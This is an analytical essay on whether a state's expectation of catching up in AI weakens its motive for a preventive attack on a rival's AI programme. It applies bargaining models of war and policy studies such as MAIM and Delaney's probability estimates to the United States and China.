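# Expected catch-up in AI and the motive for preventive attack

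## The question and the terms it needs

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) may consider using force to stop it. Its leaders have less reason to attack if they expect to have the same AI six months after the rival, because they would be risking a war to avoid six months of weakness. The same risk may start to look reasonable if they expect never to catch up.

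Most writers take the breakthrough to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of building AGI, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Nobody has yet gone to war over AI, so the claim about catching up concerns what leaders would do in a situation they have not faced.

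Some researchers have already applied this idea to China. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists China's confidence in its ability to follow fast among the reasons it might leave American AI projects alone. A fast follower is a lagging state that reproduces the leader's advances within months, at lower cost than making them first. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, describes such a strategy in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to be better at putting it to use. Preventive action could then look counterproductive to them, and espionage would take priority. A follower that depends on the leader's research also needs the leader's laboratories to stay open.

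### Prevention, pre-emption and motive

A preventive attack is the use of force, including sabotage, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the attacker does not think the rival is about to strike. An attack is pre-emptive if the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. Writers often swap the two words. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accused an American think tank of floating a "preemptive strike" on Chinese data centres. Such a strike would be preventive, because its purpose would be to keep China from reaching AGI first and nobody supposed that China was about to attack.

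Mueller's definition of "attack" includes missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and coercive threats. The possible targets include chip foundries, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. These options carry very different risks, so leaders who expect to catch up within the year might see that as reason enough to rule out a missile strike but still order a deniable cyberattack. Espionage falls outside the definition because copying a model leaves its owner as strong as before.

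The preventive motive is the gain a state sees in fighting now rather than facing a stronger rival later. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy places this motive between a shift in power and the outbreak of war. Leaders see their military power declining relative to a rising adversary and fear the consequences, but they may or may not fight. In his account, the strength of the motive depends partly on how fast leaders expect their power to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, and how likely they think a later war is. Expected catch-up mainly affects how far behind they expect to end up.

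Many states have had a motive for preventive attack but not attacked. In most historical cases, according to an essay on preventive war in Military Strategy Magazine, declining states responded to a rising rival by buying more weapons and conscripting more soldiers. Mueller likewise argues that the AI race would lead to an attack only if it gave leaders an interest in using force and deterrence then failed. The absence of attacks on AI laboratories so far is weak evidence about motive, because leaders may have had the motive but thought the consequences of attacking would be too severe.

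### The chain of beliefs

For the prospect of catching up to be the thing that holds a lagging state back, its leaders must believe all of the following:

1. The breakthrough would shift power between the two countries.
2. The shift would be large.
3. The lagging state would catch up.
4. It would do so before the leading state had used its lead.
5. Force would otherwise work, at a cost the lagging state could bear.

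These terms assume hostility between the rivals. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes a RAND framework for preventive attack in which one factor is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. That conflict could be armed, or it could take the form of excessive demands once the rival is stronger. A state that expects neither has little reason for alarm if its rival pulls ahead.

Even the belief that AGI would shift power is open to dispute. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks, at a competitive cost, before it gained any wealth or influence, and that the conversion could sometimes fail. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.)

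A decisive strategic advantage is the most extreme possible shift, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the holder must also be able to sustain the position indefinitely. This requirement is awkward because it settles by definition whether a follower can ever recover, yet the paper also discusses rivals who think an American advantage would be temporary. Without the requirement, we can ask how long such an advantage would last.

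The United States might be persuaded to race for superintelligence by the assumptions that it would confer a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these same assumptions imply a higher risk of war between great powers, because a rival that shares them has every reason to fear losing the race.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that any such advantage is coming. A country that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI is. It has many ways to keep that ability, such as disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance, much as traffickers move drugs. If Fearon is right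 and leaders agree with him, a nuclear-armed state has little reason to attack, whether or not it expects to catch up.

Lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of AI capability and the follower reaching it. Delaney points out that no single threshold is decisive. If the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, that lead would matter little, and China is unlikely to lose its standing so long as its AI stays nearly as good. He adds that with fewer chips, China might fail to compete even if it had the same models, because computing power limits how many copies of a model a state can run and how much work they can do.

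Suppose the leading state reaches some decisive capability in January and the follower reaches it in July. The monopoly period, the interval in which only one state has that capability, is six months. If the leading state needs two years to turn the capability into weapons and factories, the follower will have been working on its own for eighteen months by the time the leader's are ready. If the leading state needs only three months, it will finish in April, and the follower will reach the capability too late. The same six-month lag is therefore far more dangerous to the follower in the second case. Mueller assumed in 2025 that economies and militaries would take more than a few years to absorb AGI after its arrival, which favours the follower. Clark likewise concludes from the RAND work that slow diffusion gives states the sense that they have time to catch up, and that rapid self-improvement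 would remove that sense.

The last belief is about the use of force. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have reliable enough intelligence on the other's progress to justify starting a war. The researcher is responding to the proposal that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, which supporters call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The argument is strongest against missile campaigns and weaker against a single well-placed cyberattack.

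Expected catch-up concerns whether the lagging state will close the gap and whether it will do so in time. It also makes the feared shift in power smaller, since a gap that closes does less harm, and so justifies smaller sacrifices to prevent it. It doesn't affect whether AI shifts the balance of power at all, or whether a missile would reach its target. Peace is therefore hard to interpret, because leaders who think AGI is a fantasy or that an attack would fail will hold back whatever they believe about catching up.

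A short expected lag also makes reassurance easier. Any state with a growing lead faces a commitment problem, because it cannot credibly promise today not to exploit the greater strength it will have tomorrow. Patell and Guest observe that rivals who expect to catch up eventually need promises of restraint to hold only until the situation has changed.

### The routes and the obstacles

A lagging state can catch up with the leader in four main ways. It can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can download open weights, the trained parameters that some developers publish for anyone to run. It can steal a model's weights or the methods behind it. And it can do its own research, which is easier when it knows that the result is possible.

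Three things could close these routes or make them too slow. Export controls deny the follower the advanced chips that provide compute, the computing power needed to train and run large models. Secrecy keeps weights, methods and perhaps whole models inside the leader's laboratories. A fast takeoff could let the leader pull away before any copy was useful. Takeoff is the period in which AI that does AI research speeds up its own progress, and it is fast if it lasts weeks or months.

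These obstacles do not all block the same routes to catching up. A shortage of chips does not stop a thief from taking a model's weights, though it limits what he can do with them, and perfect secrecy would not stop the follower's own scientists from continuing their research. Whether catching up looks impossible therefore depends on which obstacles are present together and how leaders interpret them.

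### What leaders believe about the lag

Whether a state attacks depends on what its leaders expect, and they may overestimate or underestimate their lag. Leaders who think they are years behind when they are months behind could start a war over a monopoly that would have ended by itself. They may also mistake a lag of years for one of months and wait until they can no longer respond. Mueller argues more generally that the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it.

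There are good reasons to expect mistakes. Public tests compare models that companies have released, and a laboratory may have a better one that it hasn't released. Delaney thinks Chinese intelligence would probably track American technical work well, but that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder. He also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than those in the United States that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could be surprised.

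Outsiders may also misjudge who holds the lead. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The military researchers consistently treated a private company's capabilities as part of American state power. A leader in Beijing who thinks this way will see a company's unreleased model as the American government's weapon, even if that government has no access to it.

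Secrecy slows the follower down and also hides from it any evidence that the gap is small. Sarah Kreps, in the opening paper of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees the main danger in a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and prone to miscalculate. Openness might calm such fears, but it would hardly calm a follower that learned it was several years behind.

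### Two directions of attack

A state might strike to prevent a monopoly on AGI if it is behind, or to preserve one if it is ahead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compare these motives using three scenarios. They judge war unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to keep a monopoly than to stop one. They reach the same conclusion in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

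A state that is behind in AI can wait if it expects to have the leader's current AI in six months. But the leader may have a reason to attack before those six months run out. On the other hand, a follower that can catch up quickly can probably also recover quickly from a strike, and a few more months of advantage are too little to justify risking nuclear war. It is therefore harder to tell whether a short lag makes war less likely overall than whether it reduces the follower's motive to attack.

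In late 2026 the leading state is the United States and the lagging state is China. American companies make the most capable models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the work of an advocacy group, the America First Policy Institute, describes this pattern as steady from early 2025 to April 2026 and attributes it to distillation. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a commentary from RAND's programme on AGI, attributes it to China's own innovation as well as theft.

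Stokes also considers the reverse case, in which China gets to AGI first. He wants US officials to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China has it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* lists his options for stopping a leader, from sabotage and cyberattack to missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous. He treats copying and attacking as alternative responses to the same event, and better prospects for copying weaken the case for bombing.

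### What the evidence can contribute

No war has been fought over AI, so the evidence has to come from formal models of war, studies and crisis exercises, and history. Formal models can show whether an expected catch-up weakens the motive for attack, and under which assumptions it does not, but they cannot show that any leader holds those assumptions. Studies and crisis exercises put the choice to people and record their reasoning, but the participants lose nothing by ordering a strike. Leaders in the past have faced real decisions about a rival's new weapon, though nobody could copy those weapons by asking them questions, as they might with an AI system.

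Measurements of the gap between AI models show how long the lag is, at least for released models, and studying the technical routes to catching up can indicate how much longer it would become if the leader closed one of them. China's recorded conduct comes closest to direct evidence, since China is now a lagging state under export controls, but its restraint could reflect fear of nuclear retaliation as easily as confidence in catching up. Models of fast AI progress describe something that has not happened and depend heavily on disputed assumptions, but they address whether six months would still be a short time if progress sped up, which the record so far cannot show.

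## What formal models of war say about expected catch-up

Formal models treat war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, and each can accept a share of it or fight for the whole. The modeller works out what each would do if it cared only about its own payoff. Political scientists built the best-known models to explain disputes over territory and the spread of nuclear weapons. The reasoning also applies to AI, because it depends mainly on who will be stronger, by how much and for how long.

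### Why rational states usually prefer a bargain

Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy a fifth of its value, so each can expect 40 from fighting. If they split the province in half, each gets 50. A stronger state would demand more than half, but some split would still leave both sides better off than war, because they could share the 20 that fighting would destroy. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, which raises the question of why rational states ever fight.

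Fearon found essentially two explanations. One is private information. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it gains by exaggerating them, so the rival may not believe its claims and may offer too little. The other is the commitment problem, in which there is an agreement that both sides prefer to war and can see, but at least one will later have a reason to break it.

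He also considered indivisible prizes, though he doubted that they explain many wars. People often describe AGI as such a prize, since only one state can build it first. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that indivisibility itself doesn't prevent a deal. The rivals could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds that each would have in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. They don't because the loser would have no reason to honour the draw, so Powell counts indivisible prizes as another commitment problem.

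AI creates a lot of private information. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that satellites can show the size of a rival's data centres but not the algorithms running in them, and that the problem will get worse if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. He thinks more shared knowledge would probably reduce the risk of war, but he isn't sure, because a state that learns more about its rival's AI might become more alarmed.

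Powell gives a historical reason to share that doubt. In models where ignorance is the only cause of war, a state that knows what its rival would settle for always prefers to concede that much. He thinks this does not fit the 1930s. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war. A lagging state could likewise become more willing to fight once it learned how far behind it would be.

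### How a shift in power can defeat every bargain

Suppose one of the two states is about to become much stronger, as the leading state in AI would be just before its breakthrough. To keep the peace, the leading state must give the lagging state at least as much as that state could expect to get by fighting today. It can hand over everything there is to divide this year, but if that is too little, the rest has to come in later years, when the leading state will be strong enough to refuse. The lagging state knows this, so it ignores promises of large concessions later. It fights if everything there is to divide this year, plus whatever the leading state would still concede at full strength, is worth less than what it can expect from war.

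*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would rather have a reliable guarantee than a costly war.

In Powell's general version of the argument, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could each secure by fighting, so it equals the amount they save by keeping the peace.

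Between patient states, preventive war follows if the rise in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the stake that would survive a war, is larger than the share that the war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If war destroys half of it, the chance would have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible, so no shift in power makes that war worth fighting.

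In the preventive-war model that Powell adopts from Fearon, the rising state's chance of winning goes up once and stays up, so the declining state never recovers. A state that expects to catch up expects its loss of power to be temporary, so its calculation needs an extra term for the recovery.

### An illustration with catch-up added

The numbers below are an illustration built on Powell's logic. They are not estimates for the United States and China.

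Let the stake be worth 1 a year. Both states value a payoff next year at d = 0.9 times the same payoff this year, so holding the whole stake for ever is worth 1/(1 − d) = 10. If the lagging state fights today, it wins with probability p = 0.4, and the war lowers its payoff by c = 0.1 a year from then on, so war now is worth (p − c)/(1 − d) = 0.3/0.1 = 3 to it.

If it waits, the leading state can give it at most the whole of this year's stake, worth 1. Then the breakthrough comes, and the lagging state spends T years behind. During those years its chance of winning a war is only 0.1, which the cost of fighting cancels out, so the leading state can leave it with nothing. With probability q it then catches up. The old balance returns, and the lagging state's position is again worth 3, discounted for the delay. Waiting is worth at most

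1 + q × d^(T+1) × 3.

The second row from the bottom shows where waiting stops being better than a war worth 3 if the lagging state is certain to catch up (q = 1).

| Years spent behind (T) | Most that waiting can be worth | Share of this year's stake needed to buy peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 3.19 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 1.03 (more than there is) |
| For ever | 1.00 | 3.00 (more than there is) |

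So the lagging state will wait two years to catch up but not three. Different numbers would change this limit, but a longer wait always makes peace harder to secure. Doubt about catching up has the same effect as delay. With a lag of one year, the lagging state will wait only if it is at least 82% sure of catching up, because 1 + 0.82 × 0.81 × 3 is about 3.

The last column shows that even when the lagging state is certain to recover, the leading state must offer it more than its ordinary share of the stake to avoid war. That share is 0.3 a year. If the leading state offers only that in the first year, waiting through a one-year lag is worth 2.73 to the lagging state, which is less than war is worth. Expecting to catch up reduces the concession needed. A leading state that tightens export controls during the approach to AGI is withholding something its rival wants when a concession would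 do the most good.

Powell discusses bargains over sources of military power, where each concession weakens the state that makes it and encourages the other to demand more. Building on another of Fearon's models, he shows that a series of small concessions need not end in war, but a single concession can if it causes a large, sudden shift in the balance of power. Giving the lagging state chips would satisfy it today but also shorten its lag, so the leading state has good reason to offer something else.

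If the cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.35, war is worth only 0.5 to the lagging state, and the leading state can keep the peace by giving up half of one year's stake. This holds even if the lagging state has no hope of catching up. When war is costly enough, the expectation of catching up doesn't affect the lagging state's decision, because it wouldn't fight anyway. Nuclear weapons may well put the United States and China in this position, at least for open war. A deniable cyberattack has a much lower cost, so expectations about the lag would matter more to a decision about sabotage than to one about a missile strike.

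The illustration also makes the harsh assumption that the lagging state gets nothing while it is behind. If the state could be sure of keeping 0.23 a year, it would do better to wait than to fight, even with no prospect of catching up. A nuclear-armed state that nobody dares to invade might keep that much. Fearon has more recently given a similar reason for doubting that AGI will bring anyone a decisive advantage.

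### How likely is a permanent lead?

Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that if the leading state could guarantee that it would leave other countries alone and share the new wealth with them, they would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. But superintelligence might give that state a decisive strategic advantage, and it could then break its promises because no one could punish it. Delaney concludes that there could be a strong self-interested case for attacking before a rival develops superintelligence.

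His conclusion depends on how likely such an advantage is. He thinks the only state to develop superintelligence would be more than 50% likely to gain that advantage. A reader who had spent some time on the same question replied that the chance is below 10%, because hardly any of the weapons people imagine would reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate.

These two estimates lead to opposite decisions in the illustration. Suppose that only a decisive advantage could stop the lagging state from catching up. Then q is below 0.5 on Delaney's estimate and above 0.9 on his reader's. With a lag of one year, the lagging state would wait only if q were at least 0.82, so it would fight if it believed Delaney and wait if it believed his reader. Both estimates rest only on judgement.

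Another reader expects superintelligence to look like a commercial product for a long time, with military uses that spread slowly and attract little notice. To rivals, this would look more like armed forces adopting computers than like the arrival of the atomic bomb. If so, power would shift too gradually to meet Powell's condition, because the change in any one year would be smaller than what both sides gain by staying at peace.

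### The leading state's calculation

So far the leading state has waited for its rival to catch up, but it might do better by attacking first. While it is ahead, it already takes the whole stake and would win a war with probability 0.9. If the lagging state catches up after one year, the leading state will again have to give it 0.3 a year and keep 0.7. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 to the leading state. Attacking while it is still ahead is worth (0.9 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 8 if war reduces its payoff by 0.1 a year, and 7 if war reduces it by 0.2. The leading state therefore attacks if the yearly loss is 0.1 and waits if it is 0.2.

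The lagging state can't buy off the leader, because it has nothing left to offer and can't credibly promise to keep accepting nothing after it catches up. Now the lagging state is the one with the commitment problem, because its power is about to grow.

This also changes the lagging state's first decision. If it expects the leading state to strike during the year of weakness, waiting brings it one year's concession and then a war it will probably lose, for a total of 1. That is the same as the value of waiting with no hope of catching up, and less than the 3 it can get by fighting today. So the expectation of catching up restrains the lagging state only if it also believes that the leading state won't attack in the meantime.

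Surprise makes this worse. Powell shows that an advantage to striking first works like any other shift in power, because a state that decides to negotiate hands that advantage to its rival. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the stake. If a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when its rival does, no agreement is safe from a sudden attack. Sabotage of a computer network often depends on surprise, so the point may apply to AI laboratories even if not to armies.

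### Why a monopoly can be most dangerous near its end

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study the leading state's problem directly. In their model, two states take turns proposing how to divide a stake, and either can respond to an offer by going to war. The winner of a war takes the whole stake from then on, and both sides bear the costs permanently. Either state may also acquire a new military technology, with a probability that depends on its technical skill and its spying. Once one state has the technology, the other is at least as likely to get it as before, because it now knows the technology is possible and can try to steal it from the first state. A follower in AI has the same two advantages.

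Once both states have the technology, there is no war, since neither fears any further shift. The danger comes while only one of them has it. With d as before, Bas and Coe's condition for the holder to attack can take this form:

w − k + (d/(1 − d)) × λ × (m − K) > 1.

In this model, w is the holder's chance of winning while it has the monopoly, and m is how far that chance will fall once its rival catches up. The holder's yearly cost of war is k, and the two sides' combined cost is K. The chance that the rival catches up in any given year is λ.

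The condition can hold only if m is larger than K, that is, if the monopoly's military value exceeds the cost of war. In that case, a higher λ makes war more likely. With the numbers from the illustration and a war cost of 0.1 to each side, the leading state attacks once its rival's chance of catching up exceeds about 22% a year. If the war costs the leading state 0.2, it never attacks, however fast its rival is catching up.

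A lagging state that is likely to catch up soon therefore has less reason to attack, while the leading state may have more. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

Bas and Coe illustrate the danger with the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European traders began selling muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast, which then attacked tribes that had none. Violence between tribes had previously been occasional and limited. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes knew traders would soon reach their neighbours, and attacked while their advantage lasted. The case fits the model well, but it differs greatly from a contest between nuclear powers because the attackers risked little and their victims could not retaliate in kind.

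In another version of the model, the lagging state becomes more likely to succeed as its programme advances. The leading state then has reason to put off the losses of war until the lagging state looks close to success, so the danger is greatest shortly before the monopoly would have ended without a war. In the illustration, if the lagging state needs two years to catch up, the leading state likewise does better by waiting. It gets 8 by striking at once and 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 by keeping its monopoly for one more year and then striking.

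Waiting is risky because the rival may succeed earlier than expected. Bas and Coe suggest this as one reason why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first atomic test. The holder's waiting also gives the rival a reason to hide its progress. A holder that could see all of that progress would attack just before the rival succeeded, but one that could see none of it might never be sure enough to attack. An AI follower that publishes each model as soon as it is ready gives up the protection of secrecy, since anyone can measure how close it is to catching up.

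Bas and Coe (2016) develop the idea for nuclear programmes in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. One state can now choose whether to invest in a weapon, and its rival sees these efforts only imperfectly. The rival again waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Because progress and its discovery both depend partly on luck, the rival is sometimes surprised by a finished weapon and sometimes goes to war over a programme that wasn't close to success.

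A negotiated halt might avoid both outcomes. In another model, Bas and Coe find that the two sides can reach such a deal only if the alternative is a damaging conflict, and are most likely to reach one when the programme is rudimentary or nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects to get one will refuse an early offer and continue its programme. In AI, this suggests that a follower confident of closing the gap would have little interest in agreeing early to stay behind.

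### War before anyone has the technology

The situation in 2026 is closer to another part of the 2012 model, where neither state has the technology yet. War is also possible there, and becomes more likely if one side expects the technology to favour its rival and expects a war to follow once somebody has it. In Bas and Coe's model, the reward for waiting is what a state could gain from future peace beyond what it would get from a war then, so the reward is zero in any future where war breaks out anyway. The effect is absent from earlier models because power in them always shifts towards the same state. That state has no reason to start a war, so its rival has no future attack to fear.

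Bas and Coe use the example of the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes but neither had a usable weapon. Some recent historians argue that Israel feared an Egyptian attack on its nuclear reactor at Dimona. Other historians dispute this account, as Bas and Coe acknowledge, so the war is more useful as an illustration of the logic than as evidence for it.

Uncertainty about the technology makes such early wars less likely. Most inventions change the balance of power only slightly, so states that can't tell what the next one will do should expect a modest effect and won't fight over it. Israel and Egypt could look at what nuclear weapons had done for other countries, but nobody has been able to do this with AGI. As long as leaders remain unsure what AGI would do for a military, Bas and Coe's argument implies restraint, whatever those leaders believe about catching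 up. A convincing demonstration of AGI's military value could quickly change this.

### When the leading state chooses to race

In most of these models power shifts by itself, whereas AGI would come from investments that companies and governments decide to make. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, and that this alters the outcome. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the investing state knows that a dangerous build-up would bring a preventive attack and so doesn't start one. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may strike without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

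Peace under full transparency depends on a believable threat to attack. A lagging state that expects to catch up easily has less reason to carry out that threat, and if the leading state knows this, it can race ahead without much fear of being attacked. Peace holds, but the race continues. This is a difficulty for supporters of MAIM, because a lagging state's threat of sabotage becomes less convincing as its prospects of copying the leading state improve.

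The distinction between visible and hidden investment also fits AGI poorly, because a lagging state might see every new data centre being built and still not know whether the breakthrough was three years or three months away.

### Two game models of the AGI race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries racing to develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to safety. One will certainly develop AGI first and receive the larger prize. The other receives a smaller prize, which represents the benefits of adopting AGI once its rival has built it. If either country accelerates, both suffer a cost representing catastrophic risks, including war between great powers.

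A country improves its chance of coming first by accelerating when its rival doesn't. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and that a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%, which is worth 2. If the shared harm from acceleration is below 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, even if both would be better off going slowly. If the harm is above 2, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and each country needs some assurance about what the other will do.

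Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. In the meantime, the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if the benefits of ordinary progress are larger.

This model represents catching up only through the size of the second prize. If the slower country can easily copy the faster one, its prize is larger, which narrows the gap between the prizes and gives both countries less reason to rush. That is consistent with the idea that good prospects of catching up calm a lagging state. But the model sets no date by which the slower country catches up, and neither country can attack the other. The game also ends when AGI arrives, which is when the monopoly period would begin. Abraham and colleagues note that lagging developers might benefit from the leader's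 work and that this could change both countries' strategies, but they leave it to future research.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between the United States and China that includes force. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the simplest version of the game each side does best to sabotage the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come out of an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous AI. He doesn't list recovery by the losing side as a factor.

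Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can support cooperation between patient countries, but Root finds that it worsens the competition. The effect of repetition evidently depends heavily on the moves and payoffs the modeller chooses. Neither model lets a follower choose between attacking now and catching up later.

### What the models leave open

Every result above depends on numbers that nobody knows. For the United States and China, p would be the chance of winning a war between nuclear powers, and it isn't clear what winning would mean. The cost c could be the loss of several cities or a week of diplomatic protests, depending on the kind of attack. Both q and T depend on future research and on what the leading state does to protect it. Small changes in these numbers can change the result. In the illustration, a lag of three years instead of two changes the outcome from peace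 to war.

Most of the models also assume that a war removes the loser for good, whereas a raid on a data centre would only delay the rival. Bas and Coe briefly consider such limited attacks and expect the same motives to apply. They expect the choice between repeated small attacks and one decisive war to depend on which holds the rival back with smaller losses.

Even good estimates would not let anyone predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ends in fighting is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Explaining peace is no easier, and Bas and Coe admit that their model can't settle whether high costs were enough to prevent an American attack on the Soviet Union or whether the expectation of a long monopoly was also needed.

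These models usually treat a state as a single actor that weighs gains and losses for the whole country, but leaders may not reason this way. Powell shows that if winning a war would help a ruling faction stay in power, the faction may choose to fight even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. A leader whose position depended on not appearing weak towards a technological rival might attack when the lag is short or hold back when it is long.

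There is some evidence that leaders think this way. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the forces needed to deter the Soviet Union. He feared that if the United States had to bear the cost indefinitely, it might be driven into war or dictatorship, and would have to consider whether to start a war at the best moment it could choose. He never started one, but Powell cites the letter to show that a state may prefer fighting to paying for deterrence forever. Eisenhower was worried about a burden with no end in sight, which a state that expected to close the gap within a year would not face.

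## What studies and crisis exercises about AI conclude

The boldest prediction of attacks on AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival looks set to develop superintelligence alone, and to respond with cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. They think mutual sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is already the default, and they want governments to make it more stable because they consider it the safest route to superintelligence.

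### How likely is sabotage?

Delaney restates the argument as three claims, with the United States as the AI leader and China as the possible attacker, and gives each claim a rough probability.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If China expects this, it will attack to prevent it | about 60% |
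| If China attacks, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Here, losing nearly all power means that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. An attack counts only if it delays American AI by at least six months. Delaney's list of possible attacks starts with cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables. Then come frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and finally high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks the severe options are far less likely than the mild ones.

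Multiplying the three figures gives about a 25% chance that Chinese threats or attacks delay American AI by at least six months. The first two figures, which leave out the American response, give a 42% chance that China would attack at all. These are one researcher's personal estimates and aren't based on data, but they are useful for showing how much could depend on China's hopes of catching up.

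Delaney lists those hopes among the reasons China might not attack. If takeoff is fairly slow, or if China can still steal the leader's weights when AI is already speeding up AI research, no large lead opens for an attack to prevent. But he gives a different reason for settling on 60%. Although the strategic logic of attacking seems strong to him, he suspects that a government would find an attack psychologically and institutionally hard to begin.

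Delaney doesn't say how much of the remaining 40% comes from confidence in catching up. If all of it does, and China lost that confidence, the chance of an attack would rise from 42% to 70%. If China became so confident that the 60% fell by half, the chance would drop to 21%. Expectations about the lag could therefore matter a great deal, but even a China with no hope of catching up might hold back, because Delaney's figures imply a 30% chance that its leaders would not see American superintelligence as a threat on that scale.

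Copying models might not be enough either, given the chip shortage Delaney points to. A Chinese government that relied on theft could discover this only after passing up earlier chances to attack.

Delaney comes close to the central claim about catching up in a brief comparison of Russia and China. He writes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a rival's AI, because it can't otherwise compete and has less AI of its own to lose. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy a rival's more valuable ones, so a threat to retaliate only against its AI projects would not deter it. Both authors are reasoning about incentives, and neither offers evidence that Russia has considered such an attack.

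### When catching up makes sabotage more attractive

A follower close behind the leader might also benefit from sabotage. The leader could respond to attacks by moving its data centres underground or spreading its training runs over many sites. Delaney points out that this would take a lot of time, effort and money, which might give China time to catch up. A six-month delay could let a state six months behind catch up, but it would be of little use to a state five years behind. Good prospects of catching up reduce the need to attack but make a small, deniable attack more useful. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the follower thinks it would get caught.

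Security at the leader's laboratories affects both theft and sabotage. For readers who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests that laboratories should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what the laboratories were doing, and cyberattacks would work well enough to make missiles unnecessary. The same weaknesses would let rivals copy the models. If the United States fixed those weaknesses, China would lose a way to catch up and a mild form of attack. It would then have to wait, do its own research or use more violence.

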